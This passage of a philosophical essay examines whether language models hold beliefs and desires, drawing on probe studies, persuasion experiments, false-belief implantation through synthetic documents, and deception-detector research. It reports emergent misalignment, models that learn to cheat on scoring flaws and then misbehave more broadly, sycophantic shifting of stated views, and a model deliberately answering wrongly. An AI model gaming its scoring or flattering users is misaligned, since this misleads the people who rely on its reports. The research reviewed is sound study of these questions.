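The researchers also trained models to be these characters. They scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Training on 300 answers in the character's voice raised the scores of statements the character would have believed by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on its own reflections in character, raised them by 0.12. The largest change, 0.28, came from training models on bad medical advice, with no character involved. This training makes models malicious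 in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment, and it moved the probe scores of statements denying or praising historical atrocities towards "true".

The models' behaviour roughly matched the probe results. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote one of the false statements into the model's reply and then had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models with the lighter character training defended the false claim 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for statements that were true both then and now. They often withdrew the false claim while still talking like Darwin. Models with the more thorough training defended the false claims 62 per cent of the time, and models trained on bad medical advice defended theirs 56 per cent of the time.

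These results limit what the Gemma experiments can show about role play in general. Adopting a voice and a biography did not reverse the probe's readings, but a conversation in which the model had already taken a position on the topic of the questions did. The two teams also used different models and probes, so the conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. The placement of the test statements seems less important. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's turn, while the Gemma study read answers in the model's turn, but Sturgeon and colleagues' findings did not change significantly when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

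### Opinions, and the actions that go with them

Users are more likely to talk a question through with one chatbot, or give it a long document to read, than to stage an argument between two. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both conversation and reading in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, had it hold a conversation or read a document, and then asked again. They recorded both its stated opinion and an action that implied one. For example, a model might say whether it supports veganism and separately choose a restaurant for a user.

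Pairs of models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. Either the two debated from opposite sides, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with an assigned technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases after a debate and in 72.7 per cent after persuasion with facts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position in about a quarter of cases under either method. Its tendency to refuse unsafe requests probably helped it keep its position, since it often ended up persuading the other model that the request was harmful.

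In the reading test, models answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure or thinker. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers, and the other five models changed between 6.7 and 18.4 per cent. When the models did their own web research on the same subjects, they mostly changed fewer answers, perhaps because the research software gave them short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

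Some of this change must be chance. A model that picks the same side of a question nine times in ten will switch between two askings 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if it reads nothing in between. Most of the models changed about that much after reading. Still, reading seems to have had a real effect, because the changes consistently went in the political direction of the text, which random switching would not do, and because longer readings generally produced more change when the texts were conservative. The results for GPT-5 in conversation don't depend on this extra evidence, because it switched more than half the time, which is more than picking sides at random would produce.

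The models may have been responding to the general tone of a text as much as to its arguments. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question and had the models read the rest. In a test with three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers whether it read the full texts or versions without the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers chose these sentences by comparing their general meaning with the question, so they may have left in some that mattered.

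The models' actions changed as well as their stated opinions, but not always by the same amount. After debates, GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated opinions and 40.6 per cent of its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 per cent of its opinions and 40.0 per cent of its actions. Stated opinions changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing throughout the conversation. Geng and colleagues interpret these results as partial agreement between what models say and do. However, these totals cannot show that a model acted differently on the same questions where it had changed its mind, as one would expect if a single belief caused both changes. The researchers also retested the models immediately after the conversations, so they do not know how long the changes last.

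A model can change its stated position during a conversation without reversing an opinion, because it may have stated none at the start. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 conversations between ten models and simulated users. The model's position stayed the same from the first turn to the fifth in only 31.5 per cent of them. But in 26.6 per cent, the model began by staying neutral or declining to answer and ended by agreeing with the claim, so it had no earlier stated view to reverse. When asked directly, the models typically began by denying that they hold personal opinions and later stated them.

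### How much context it takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how much context would be needed to change a model's answers. They treat earlier text as evidence about which of two ways of behaving the model should adopt, similar to Andreas's account of how a model infers who wrote a document.

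They gave Llama 3.1 8B statements that a person with a certain outlook would make, such as a psychopath or someone who thinks life has no meaning, and asked whether it would say the same. Normally the model declines. The researchers put up to 128 examples before the question, in each of which the assistant had answered as that person would. They predicted the odds of an answer in character with this equation:

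log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

The logit in Smolin and Wilder's formula is the log odds. The term b is the model's initial leaning, which is negative for outlooks it normally rejects. N is the number of examples, γ is their weight, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before. In the last term, which covers steering, m is how hard the researchers push the activations and a is how strongly the model responds.

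Suppose that b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The examples then contribute 0.8 times the square root of their number:

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of an answer in character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 9 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 25 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The evidence builds up steadily, but the behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone who stopped testing after nine examples would find the model's apparent belief fairly firm, although forty more examples would reverse it. The tipping point, where the log odds are zero, is N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 5² = 25 examples here. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds lowers the tipping point to about 14 examples.

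The formula, which has four adjustable numbers for each outlook, very closely predicted results it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98, and it predicted the tipping points almost as well. Bigelow and colleagues got similar results with two other models of about the same size, and with a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative news. Steering had no clear effect in at least one further model.

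The formula's accuracy is good evidence that context changes answers in an orderly way, but weaker evidence about beliefs, because the researchers assume that the probability of an answer in character equals the model's degree of belief that the outlook applies. The belief in question is also about how to behave, since the examples contain no new information on whether life has meaning. The formula describes averages over many prompts and a choice between two options, so it will not predict when a particular conversation will reverse the model's answers. In the Gemma results on opposite day, the announcement weakened the probe's readings and the examples then reversed them. This is the same general shape, but three exchanges are too few to fit a curve.

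### What stands up to challenge

Some apparent beliefs are much harder to dislodge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained false beliefs into Llama 3.3 70B and then tried to argue it out of them. False beliefs are useful here because a model that defends a well-known truth may be repeating what its whole training text agrees on. If it defends a falsehood that researchers recently invented, the new training must be responsible.

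The researchers implanted 24 falsehoods, mostly one at a time, and compared three ways of doing it. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of the context, which they chose as the most convincing of 20. The second was to edit the model's weights to replace one fact with another. For the third, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the falsehood for granted, then trained the model under study on these along with ordinary web pages. One set treated 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, when it is really about 350°F.

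Both the prompt and the document training affected much more than direct answers. A model trained on the cake documents used 450°F when writing software for an oven, and the falsehood also influenced its estimates of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Direct editing usually failed on these indirect tasks.

Models given a falsehood only in a prompt often gave it up when challenged, while models trained on invented documents that supported it mostly kept it. In separate tests, the researchers told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the falsehood, and had a second language model argue against it for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The trained models sometimes tried to persuade the other model with supporting details from the invented documents. Giving a trained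 model more time to think made almost no difference. In a test with Qwen3 32B, the model sometimes noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on the false answer, 450°F.

The exceptions were falsehoods that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) used the cube when solving physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage making the same claim, it could identify the claim as false. Training therefore seems to have added a new answer without removing the old one.

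Probe readings did not predict which falsehoods would survive a challenge. An ordinary truth probe marked most of the falsehoods as true whether they came from the prompt or from training, but only the trained ones held up well. A prompt that presented a falsehood as fact, with convincing detail, changed the probe's readings, while a prompt to speak as a historical character such as Darwin hardly did. Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented events from after the model's training data ended. They caution that a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the falsehood, since the artificial documents may leave traces of their own.

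A falsehood stated in the prompt can withstand some challenge, but one trained into the weights seems to withstand it better. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of falsehoods, each with its falsehood stated at the top between special markers. They then placed a new falsehood between the markers in the prompt. The original model answered simple questions as if the new falsehood were true, without attributing it to the prompt, 9 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 other falsehoods, it did so 86 per cent of the time. In a two-step challenge, the user asked whether the model was sure and then claimed that authoritative sources disagreed. The trained model resisted better than the original, but less well than models with the falsehood trained into their weights.

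All these challenges attack the belief openly, with doubts, counterarguments or appeals to authority. In the chakra conversation, the model instead role-played the other side until it was asked the questions. A belief might survive four turns of argument but not a role play, or the reverse.

Training on documents can also fail when a belief is meant to change a model's behaviour outside the belief's own subject. Models that learn to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring can start to misbehave in other ways. Researchers hoped to prevent this by first teaching a model that such cheating is acceptable because it helps developers find the flaws. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Llama 3.3 70B that belief with about 56,000 artificial documents. The training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

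## What a reversal does and does not show

Suppose a woman says at noon that sound can't cross a vacuum and at one o'clock that it can, and nobody has given her a reason to change her mind. Her friends may wonder whether she ever had a view. Congdon drew a similar conclusion about language models from how easily an instruction to play a villain reverses their quasi-beliefs. Set out in steps, the argument is:

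1. A belief lasts until evidence changes it.
2. Some conversations reverse what a model appears to believe without giving it any evidence.
3. Therefore, people who attribute beliefs to the model because of its answers are not describing beliefs.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that the same believer gave the answers before and after the reversal.

### Whether only evidence changes a belief

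Taken strictly, the claim that only evidence changes a belief is probably false even of people. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, cites research suggesting that people often keep a belief when they have evidence against it. She also mentions a theory, which she neither accepts nor rejects, that considering almost any claim makes people believe it at first, even if nothing supports it.

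Many philosophers accept a weaker claim, that believers are strongly inclined to follow the evidence. Helton worries that even this might exclude too many human beliefs, so she requires only that believers be able to follow it. She argues that anyone with strong evidence against a belief rationally ought to revise it, and that nobody has a rational duty to do what their psychological mechanisms and skills don't allow. On her view, then, anyone who believes something must be able to revise it if strong evidence against it turns up. A state that its owner cannot revise in this way is something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

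Helton's test case is Sheryl, who has good reason to think that the farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain lesion makes her unable to give the idea up. She sees posters announcing the move to Sundays, and even visits the market on a Sunday by accident, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton denies that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays. Critics can object that Sheryl says so sincerely, acts on it and reasons from it, which looks like more than enough for belief. Helton replies that someone with a long-lasting fantasy can do all of this too. In a novel she discusses, a girl whose uncle abuses her copes by maintaining that he is a vampire. The girl asserts this, acts on it and draws conclusions from it, but Helton doubts that she believes it, because her knowledge of what her uncle really does keeps the fantasy going.

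A belief that changes too easily does not violate Helton's condition. Some of the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues trained into models are more likely to violate it. Their version of Qwen3 sometimes wrote that the usual advice is to bake a cake at 350°F but still answered 450°F. If no evidence in a conversation could change that answer, the model would be in Sheryl's position, and Helton would have to say that it did not believe the answer.

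Helton's vampire example is also a problem for anyone who identifies beliefs from behaviour alone. If she is right, even a claim that guides what someone says, does and infers across many situations might be part of a pretence.

Someone who argues from reversals that language models lack beliefs can rely on the weaker premise that beliefs do not usually reverse completely for no reason. This premise is hard to deny. Given this premise, a reversal is evidence that the model had no belief, but there could be other explanations.

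### Whether the conversation supplied evidence

Opposite day is a clear case of a reversal without evidence. In other cases, the context may have given the model some evidence.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They wanted an example of a model lying about its identity. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen or used prompts similar to those that people use to bypass a model's safety training. They concluded that the system prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

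If so, Gemini had a reason to change its answer, and the case would be an ordinary revision rather than a reversal without evidence. A chatbot has few ways to find out its own name, and developers often state it in the system prompt.

Gemini may instead have been following instructions, since its makers train it to obey a system prompt over many turns. Smith and colleagues considered this and rejected it because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Their comparison helps but may not settle the matter, because people expect a pretence to stop when someone calls it off. An obedient model might therefore drop a pretended role but keep a stated identity.

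The scripts that researchers replayed as Gemma's own words are also a less clear case than opposite day. Someone who read a genuine transcript of her own remarks would have some evidence about her opinions, but not much about whether they were true. Gemma has no other record of the conversation to compare with the script. Still, nothing suggests that the chakra script contained good evidence about chakras, so the second premise is true of opposite day and probably true of the chakra conversation.

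### Four readings of the Gemma results

Even where both premises hold, someone can explain the reversals without denying that the model had beliefs. At least four readings are available:

- **No belief.** Gemma never had a view about the topic, and its answers followed whatever text came before them.
- **Revision.** Gemma had one view and the conversation gave it another.
- **Character.** The later answers express the beliefs of a character that Gemma had started to play.
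- **Correct reply.** The probe does not measure what Gemma takes to be true. It measures which answer counts as correct at that point in the conversation.

The table shows how well each reading explains the five main findings of Lampinen and colleagues.

| Finding | No belief | Revision | Character | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts hold | badly | well | well | well |
| On-topic facts flip | well | well | well | well |
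| Readings alternate with the role | well | badly | well | well |
| Labelled fiction has little effect | partly | well | well | well |
| Replayed scripts suffice | well | partly | well | well |

Gemma's answers on general facts survived both long conversations, which is hard to explain if it had no beliefs about anything. Someone who favours the no-belief interpretation can limit it to the topics that flipped. This limited version has some support, because even with no earlier text Gemma made more mistakes on those topics than on general facts, which suggests a less settled view. But it still has trouble explaining the effect of the stories. If Gemma's answers simply followed the surrounding text, a long story about a language model that becomes conscious should have moved the readings a good deal, but it moved them much less than the conversation did.

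The argument between two copies of a model is the hardest result to explain on the revision reading. The probe's readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed, so Gemma would have had to change its mind with each message. People can waver while listening to a debate, but they don't usually agree with whoever is talking. The replayed scripts are a smaller problem. A person would disown a forged transcript, but a model that cannot tell it is forged might revise its view as it would after a real conversation.

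Lampinen and colleagues think the changes come from the model playing a role and not from a more fundamental change in its knowledge or beliefs, partly because live and replayed conversations had similar effects. This character reading fits all five findings. It also explains why the stories had so little effect, since they describe other people and the model still speaks as itself.

The character reading explains results outside the table less well. When Sturgeon and colleagues had a model play Darwin, it took on his name, era and job, but the probe's output hardly changed. A supporter could reply that some roles go deeper than others, but that reply is weak unless they specify which roles go deep before anyone looks at the probe.

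Lampinen and colleagues addressed the simplest form of the correct-reply reading by adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training. The retrained probe may still measure what would be correct according to whoever the model is speaking as, which is a subtler form of the same reading. Part of the change also seems to come from the measurement. In the consciousness conversation, the scores for both true and false answers drifted somewhat towards "false". "Yes" and "no" cannot both be false answers to the same question, so this shared drift can't reflect a new opinion. The reversal was still clear despite the drift.

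A second method failed more plainly as a measurement. Lampinen and colleagues also tried the approach of Collin Burns and colleagues, which looks for a truth direction using coherence alone. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90 per cent of new general questions correctly when no text came before them. After a long conversation, many of those runs did worse than chance on general questions, although Gemma still answered 95 per cent of those questions correctly. Anyone relying on this method would have reported a reversal of belief about basic science that did not appear in Gemma's answers.

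The correct-reply reading concerns only the probe, so it cannot explain why Gemma's own answers changed. Someone who accepts it still needs one of the other three readings to explain the change.

In the conversations studied so far, the character and correct-reply readings make nearly the same predictions, because the characters say what they think. Their predictions would differ if a character lied. Suppose the model plays a fraudulent healer who thinks chakras are nonsense but tells his clients that they are real. If a client asked him whether chakras are real, a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would mark "no" as true, while a probe that tracked correct replies would mark "yes" as true, because that is the correct reply for him to give. Lampinen and colleagues did not test a case like this.

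The reversals therefore give little support to the conclusion that models have no beliefs, since that reading makes it hardest to explain why general facts stay steady. They do undermine a common way of attributing beliefs, because what Gemma says about chakras at the end of that conversation is a poor guide to what it will say about them in the next one.

### The excuse of an added desire

An interpreter can explain the wrong answers by saying that Gemma kept its belief about sound but also came to want to join in, like a person playing along on opposite day.

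People often excuse each other for behaviour that doesn't fit a belief. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) argues that believing something means matching, closely enough, the pattern of behaviour, thought and feeling that people associate with that belief. In one of its examples, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it to a thirsty guest. His denial departs from the pattern, but it doesn't count against his belief because he only denies it to guests who might drink the beer. When nobody is there to ask for one, he will still go to the fridge. If he denied having beer without such a reason, we would expect him to depart from the pattern in other ways too, and would conclude that he didn't know it was there.

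Smith and colleagues describe a reply from Gemma that gives unusually good grounds for an excuse of this kind. In their test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that the right answer will let him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that it "wanted" both to refuse and to follow the format instruction. The explanation is further evidence of those desires, in addition to the wrong answer.

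An interpreter who needs no independent evidence for a desire can make any attributed belief fit a model's answers. Suppose a model answers ten chemistry questions and gets the third, sixth and seventh wrong. The interpreter could say that it believed the textbook answer to all ten and wanted to give false answers to those three. She could explain any other pattern of mistakes the same way, so no set of ten answers could prove her wrong.

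To make the excuse testable, she has to say in advance when the desire applies and what it should lead to. Then she can estimate its strength from some of the answers in the reversed context and predict the rest. The published percentages for opposite day allow a rough test of this kind. Suppose that Gemma keeps its usual views and reverses a share c of its answers, forgetting the game the rest of the time. If it normally gets a share a of the questions right, the share it gets right on opposite day should be:

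(1 − c)a + c(1 − a)

If Gemma never forgot the game, c would be 1, and its 99.0 per cent on general facts would become 1.0 per cent. The actual figure was 11.8 per cent, which gives c = 0.89. A single wish to play along, with the same rate of lapses throughout, should then predict the results on the other subjects:

| Questions | Correct with no earlier text | Predicted if all answers reverse | Predicted if 89% reverse | Found on opposite day |
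|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 1.0 | 11.8 (fitted) | 11.8 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 10.0 | 18.8 | 26.7 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 13.6 | 21.6 | 45.5 |

The prediction for identity is reasonably good. The percentages suggest there were 30 questions, so the prediction is off by only two or three answers, which could be chance. The prediction for consciousness is much worse. Gemma got about 10 of 22 questions right, but a wish to play along would lead us to expect about 5. If the questions were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

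The explanation that Gemma's belief is unchanged and it wishes to comply works fairly well for basic facts and identity, but it is less convincing for consciousness. The interpreter might account for the consciousness result in the game by adding that Gemma is reluctant to claim consciousness even there, which is plausible for a model that normally denies being conscious. But that reluctance should also have made Gemma hold back in the consciousness conversation, where it got 64 per cent of the same questions wrong.

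The formula also shows that the chakra conversation was not another opposite day. Gemma normally got 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions right. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 22.2 per cent, and reversing fewer would have raised its score. It scored zero. Its answers look more like those of someone who accepts chakras throughout than like a game of opposites, which favours the character or revision reading. The set had only 18 questions, of which Gemma normally got 14 right, so this inference rests on about four answers.

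A more direct test of whether a model is playing a part is to ask it to stop. Smith and colleagues tried this with prompts from MASK, a set of honesty tests. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent under pressure to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers told Gemini across the MASK prompts that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it almost always said it was Gemini.

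That is decent evidence that the agent was a performance, though the request to stop is also new text and may cause the change rather than reveal it. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model's readiness to drop the role shows that it disbelieved it all along. Lampinen and colleagues extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model reviews and criticises its replies. This moved the probe's readings part of the way back, but not far enough for the correct answers to score higher again.

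### People with divided beliefs

People often have no single, settled answer to give, though the comparison with a person who reverses her opinion within an hour assumes that they normally do. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch she criticises a friend's parenting and sincerely denies that her own son has any such problem. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him and sees through his denials. She would tell her therapist one thing and take it back when her mood changed.

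Geraldine is quite sure in some situations that her son smokes and quite sure in others that he doesn't, which is different from being 50 per cent confident that he does. Schwitzgebel thinks that even someone who knew everything about her could not say that she believed it or that she didn't, and that there is no further fact to discover. He named this condition an in-between state of belief in *In Between* (2001). The best description of Geraldine says how she reacts in each situation.

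Gemma fits a similar description. It denies having conscious experiences in most conversations and claims to have them after some others. On Schwitzgebel's approach, "Does Gemma really believe that it is conscious?" may have no yes-or-no answer, even when researchers know all its dispositions. This is a weaker claim than that Gemma has no beliefs, and it does not affect Gemma's belief about sound. Schwitzgebel's account does not fully transfer to models, however, because the pattern for a belief includes feelings, such as surprise on finding the fridge empty, and nobody knows whether a language model has any. A model could at most match the parts of the pattern that concern behaviour and reasoning.

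Other philosophers say that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, and that different fragments guide behaviour on different occasions. Norby's *Against fragmentation* adapts David Lewis's 1982 example. In Norby's version, Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west, and that the two are parallel. He has never noticed the contradiction because he has never thought of all three at once. Some of the directions he gives fit the first two beliefs, and others fit the third.

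Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose describing such people with a table. Each row names a circumstance and the information available to the person in it. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. He says at once that she is the person in 23-H when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but he can't come up with her name when someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H. Similarly, language models that learn that A is B can fail to infer that B is A.

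In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo assign each row a full set of degrees of belief, so the same mind can be confident of a claim in one circumstance and doubt it in another.

Norby objects that appealing to fragments may explain nothing. Suppose someone behaves as if a claim is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. If "active" only means that the fragment is guiding her behaviour, this only means that she behaves as if the claim is true when she behaves as if it is true. Norby adds that people who are only being polite also fit the description. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, a listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may go along with it to keep the conversation moving, acting for a while as if the tooth were gold without believing it. Fragments therefore carry the same risk as added desires, because an interpreter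 can invent a new one for every surprise. The interpreter also can't use them to tell belief from pretence.

Elga and Rayo accept that a table with too many rows would be just a list of dispositions. They want rows narrow enough to capture as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to make the description systematic. For Gemma, one row might cover questions about a topic on which it has just argued the unusual side, and another might cover everything else. That table would be useful if it predicted what happens after scripts on new topics. If every script needed its own row, the table would only record the results. Elga and Rayo also point out that a table predicts actions only when combined with the person's desires, so we would still need to know a model's desires after dividing its beliefs into fragments.

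Models differ from people in other ways. If someone drew Magellan a map, he would see the contradiction, correct it and probably remember the correction the next day. A model can also correct itself in a conversation, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless something stores it. Geraldine makes her denials because the truth about her son is painful to her, whereas Gemma took up chakras because researchers pasted in a script, and a different script would have produced something else.

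Schwitzgebel says that if cases like Geraldine's were the norm, our usual patterns for describing belief would serve little purpose. They work because people who fit part of a pattern tend to fit the rest. Whether the same is true of language models depends on how common such reversals are in ordinary use, but the experiments on Gemma covered only a few conversations, some chosen for being extreme.

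### The comparison with animals

Smith and colleagues argue that attributing beliefs to a language model is harder than attributing them to an animal. They call the beliefs of models "far more context dependent than animal or human beliefs". They take Dennett's approach to belief, so they are not denying that models have beliefs. Their concern is the practical problem of testing lie detectors. Testing one requires examples of models lying, and to label an example as a lie, researchers have to know what the model believed at the time. A model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be lying, playing a part, or stating a belief that has changed with the context.

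They picture belief, desire and action as a triangle in which any two help an observer work out the third. With animals, the observer can usually fill in the desire, because most animals want to eat, escape danger, fight off rivals and mate. If a hungry dog trots past a bag with a sausage in it, the owner can conclude that it hasn't noticed the sausage. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the belief and the desire, so one action is compatible with many pairs of the two. Knowing the model's training objective doesn't help much, because the model need not have that objective as a goal, just as animals don't think about leaving many descendants even though evolution favours those that do.

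A chat model also only produces text. The best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts what he said, such as paying cash for a car after claiming to be penniless. When a chat model contradicts itself, an observer has only two conflicting statements and no obvious reason to treat either as expressing the model's real belief.

The claim about animals is a judgement from experience, not a measurement. Smith and colleagues support it with a handful of prompts, mostly given to Google's own models. Nobody has run a matching test on animals, and one would be hard to design. A researcher can replace all of a model's information about its recent past, including its own apparent remarks, in a fraction of a second. The nearest equivalent for a person would be implanting an hour of false memories, which might change her opinions too. Some of the contrast may therefore arise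 because researchers can alter models in ways they can't alter animals. This makes little practical difference to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer, since users can alter the context too.

Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act, such as programming agents, because their actions can contradict what they say. They warn that behaviour in realistic settings has more possible explanations, so it may be no easier to label. Smolin and Wilder reduced the uncertainty differently, by telling each model what it would win or lose so that they could infer its belief from its choice. This works only if the model tries to win the points, which is an assumption about its desires.

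## Whether desires are as well supported as beliefs

Most evidence about a model's beliefs depends on an assumption about its desires, usually that it is trying to answer truthfully or to do as the user asks. Desires matter in ordinary conversation, too, and Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people ask questions because they want to know something and think the hearer may know it. He finds it easier to ask whether language models have such reasons than whether they understand what they say.

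### Why a desire is harder to check

If a model says that sound crosses a vacuum, anyone can check its answer against physics. Researchers rely on such checks when they train truth probes on statements they have labelled true or false. They can't label desires this way, because a desire is neither true nor false. To train a probe for a model's desires, they would have to know already what those desires are or use the model's own choices as labels, in which case the probe couldn't serve as an independent check on those choices.

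The training text also supports belief better than desire. The people who wrote it agree that sound can't cross a vacuum because they all live in the same world, but some want lower taxes and others want higher ones. Learning to predict all of them pushes a network towards one answer about sound but not towards any one desire. A chatbot's apparent desires must therefore come largely from its later training and from the prompt.

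A prompt can supply a goal entirely, as when a user types "Your aim is to sell this car." If the prompt also makes a false claim about the car, the model may have enough information about cars to contradict it, but it has nothing comparable to check the aim against.

### Instructions, obedience and preference

Suppose a user tells a programming agent to make a failing test pass, and for the next hour its edits all make sense as attempts to do that. Making the test pass is an instructed goal. Its content comes from the prompt, and it normally ends with the task.

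The agent also has a disposition to follow instructions, which comes from later training and is present in every conversation. An accountant who spends Monday on a bakery's tax return and Tuesday on a florist's may have no lasting desire about either business, but on both days she wants to do her job. The agent's disposition to comply similarly explains why it takes up so many unrelated goals.

A persistent preference has content that the current instructions did not supply. Congdon's example was the support for animal welfare that Claude models show across conversations. Such a preference is easiest to detect when it conflicts with an instruction. For example, Gemma deliberately gave a wrong letter to a user who wanted to make a biological weapon, and the instructions alone could not explain that response.

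Researchers can separate an instructed goal, a readiness to comply and a persistent preference by changing the instruction. If they ask a model to write in favour of factory farming and then against it, the instructed goal should reverse while the readiness to comply stays the same. A persistent preference for animal welfare might show up as a refusal, an added warning or a weaker essay on one side. Chalmers's term "quasi-desire" covers all three, since in each case the model behaves as if it wants something.

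### Whether the outputs promote a goal

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein test for desires by asking whether the pursuit of goals best explains a model's outputs. A system that wants something should take different routes to it as circumstances change. One objection is that a model that only produces text has few ways to pursue a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires.

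Their evidence from games comes from a study by Mei and colleagues. In the Ultimatum Game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. The older of two ChatGPT models offered more if it had previously played the responder. The newer model's offers did not change, but it asked for less as the responder if it had previously played the proposer.

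Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that the models can reason about the other player. It is less clear what the models wanted. A model that has received offers may have learned that low ones are risky, in which case only its beliefs have changed and it still wants as much money as it can get. It may instead have come to care more about the other player. Or the earlier game may just be more text in the context, from which the model produces its next offer without having any goal.

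Programming agents provide richer evidence, since they break a task into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that it is natural to describe this in terms of desires and intentions, but see three complications. The user sets the agent's goal. The agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last. And its behaviour may come from a mix of pretraining, later training, developers' instructions and users' requests, with no clear order of priority.

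The first of these complications is the least serious, because people also take on goals when someone asks them to and pursue them in earnest. It does affect which desire the evidence supports. If an agent works for an hour to make a test pass, that is good evidence that it wants the test to pass during that hour and that it is disposed to do what users ask. It is no evidence that the agent cares about the test apart from the request.

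Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one agent wants to write a poem and another wants to win at chess. On this view, each agent's desires are coherent but last no longer than the conversation.

The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the different outputs. The model would then say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. Such a goal would be a lasting desire. But nearly any answer would please somebody, so testing this explanation requires a prediction made in advance. Suppose one user says she wants harsh criticism of her novel and another says he wants encouragement about his. A model that wants to please them should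 be harsher with the first. If it praises both novels equally, it has a habit of praising regardless of what the user wants.

Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat the games as only suggestive evidence, and call for experiments that vary the prompts around a game and test whether the model's strategy stays the same.

### Agents that keep their goals in a file

*AI Wellbeing* makes a stronger claim about a particular kind of agent. Its main example is the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controls each character. Each character has a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals, and a growing file of observations. The program picks out the important observations and prompts the model to draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the next day. The plan determines what the character does, but the character can revise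 it if something unexpected happens.

According to the paper, the best candidate for a character's desire that P is a sentence in its file that attributes the desire to it. The sentence counts as a desire because of how the surrounding program uses it. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the whole town because the program fed that stored goal into its plans. Some philosophers also think that desires direct attention, and the characters consult their goals when deciding whether to respond to a new observation.

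These stored goals avoid some of the problems with attributing desires to ordinary chatbots. A researcher can read the goal, replace "Valentine's Day party" with "chess tournament", and see whether the invitations change. The goal also lasts as long as the file does, even though the underlying model retains nothing between calls. Such a goal is probably the clearest case of a lasting desire in a system built on a language model, if having a desire requires only the right pattern of thought and action.

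Some theories of desire require a capacity for feeling. On the hedonic theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so an agent that feels nothing has no desires. *AI Wellbeing* replies that someone could act from duty without any pleasure, and that most theories of desire do not mention consciousness.

Even if the reply succeeds, the desire belongs to the whole agent, including its files and the program that processes them. The same language model could run both the party's host and a neighbour who hates parties, so the file can't show what, if anything, the model wants when nobody has written a goal for it.

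### Fitting a scale of preference

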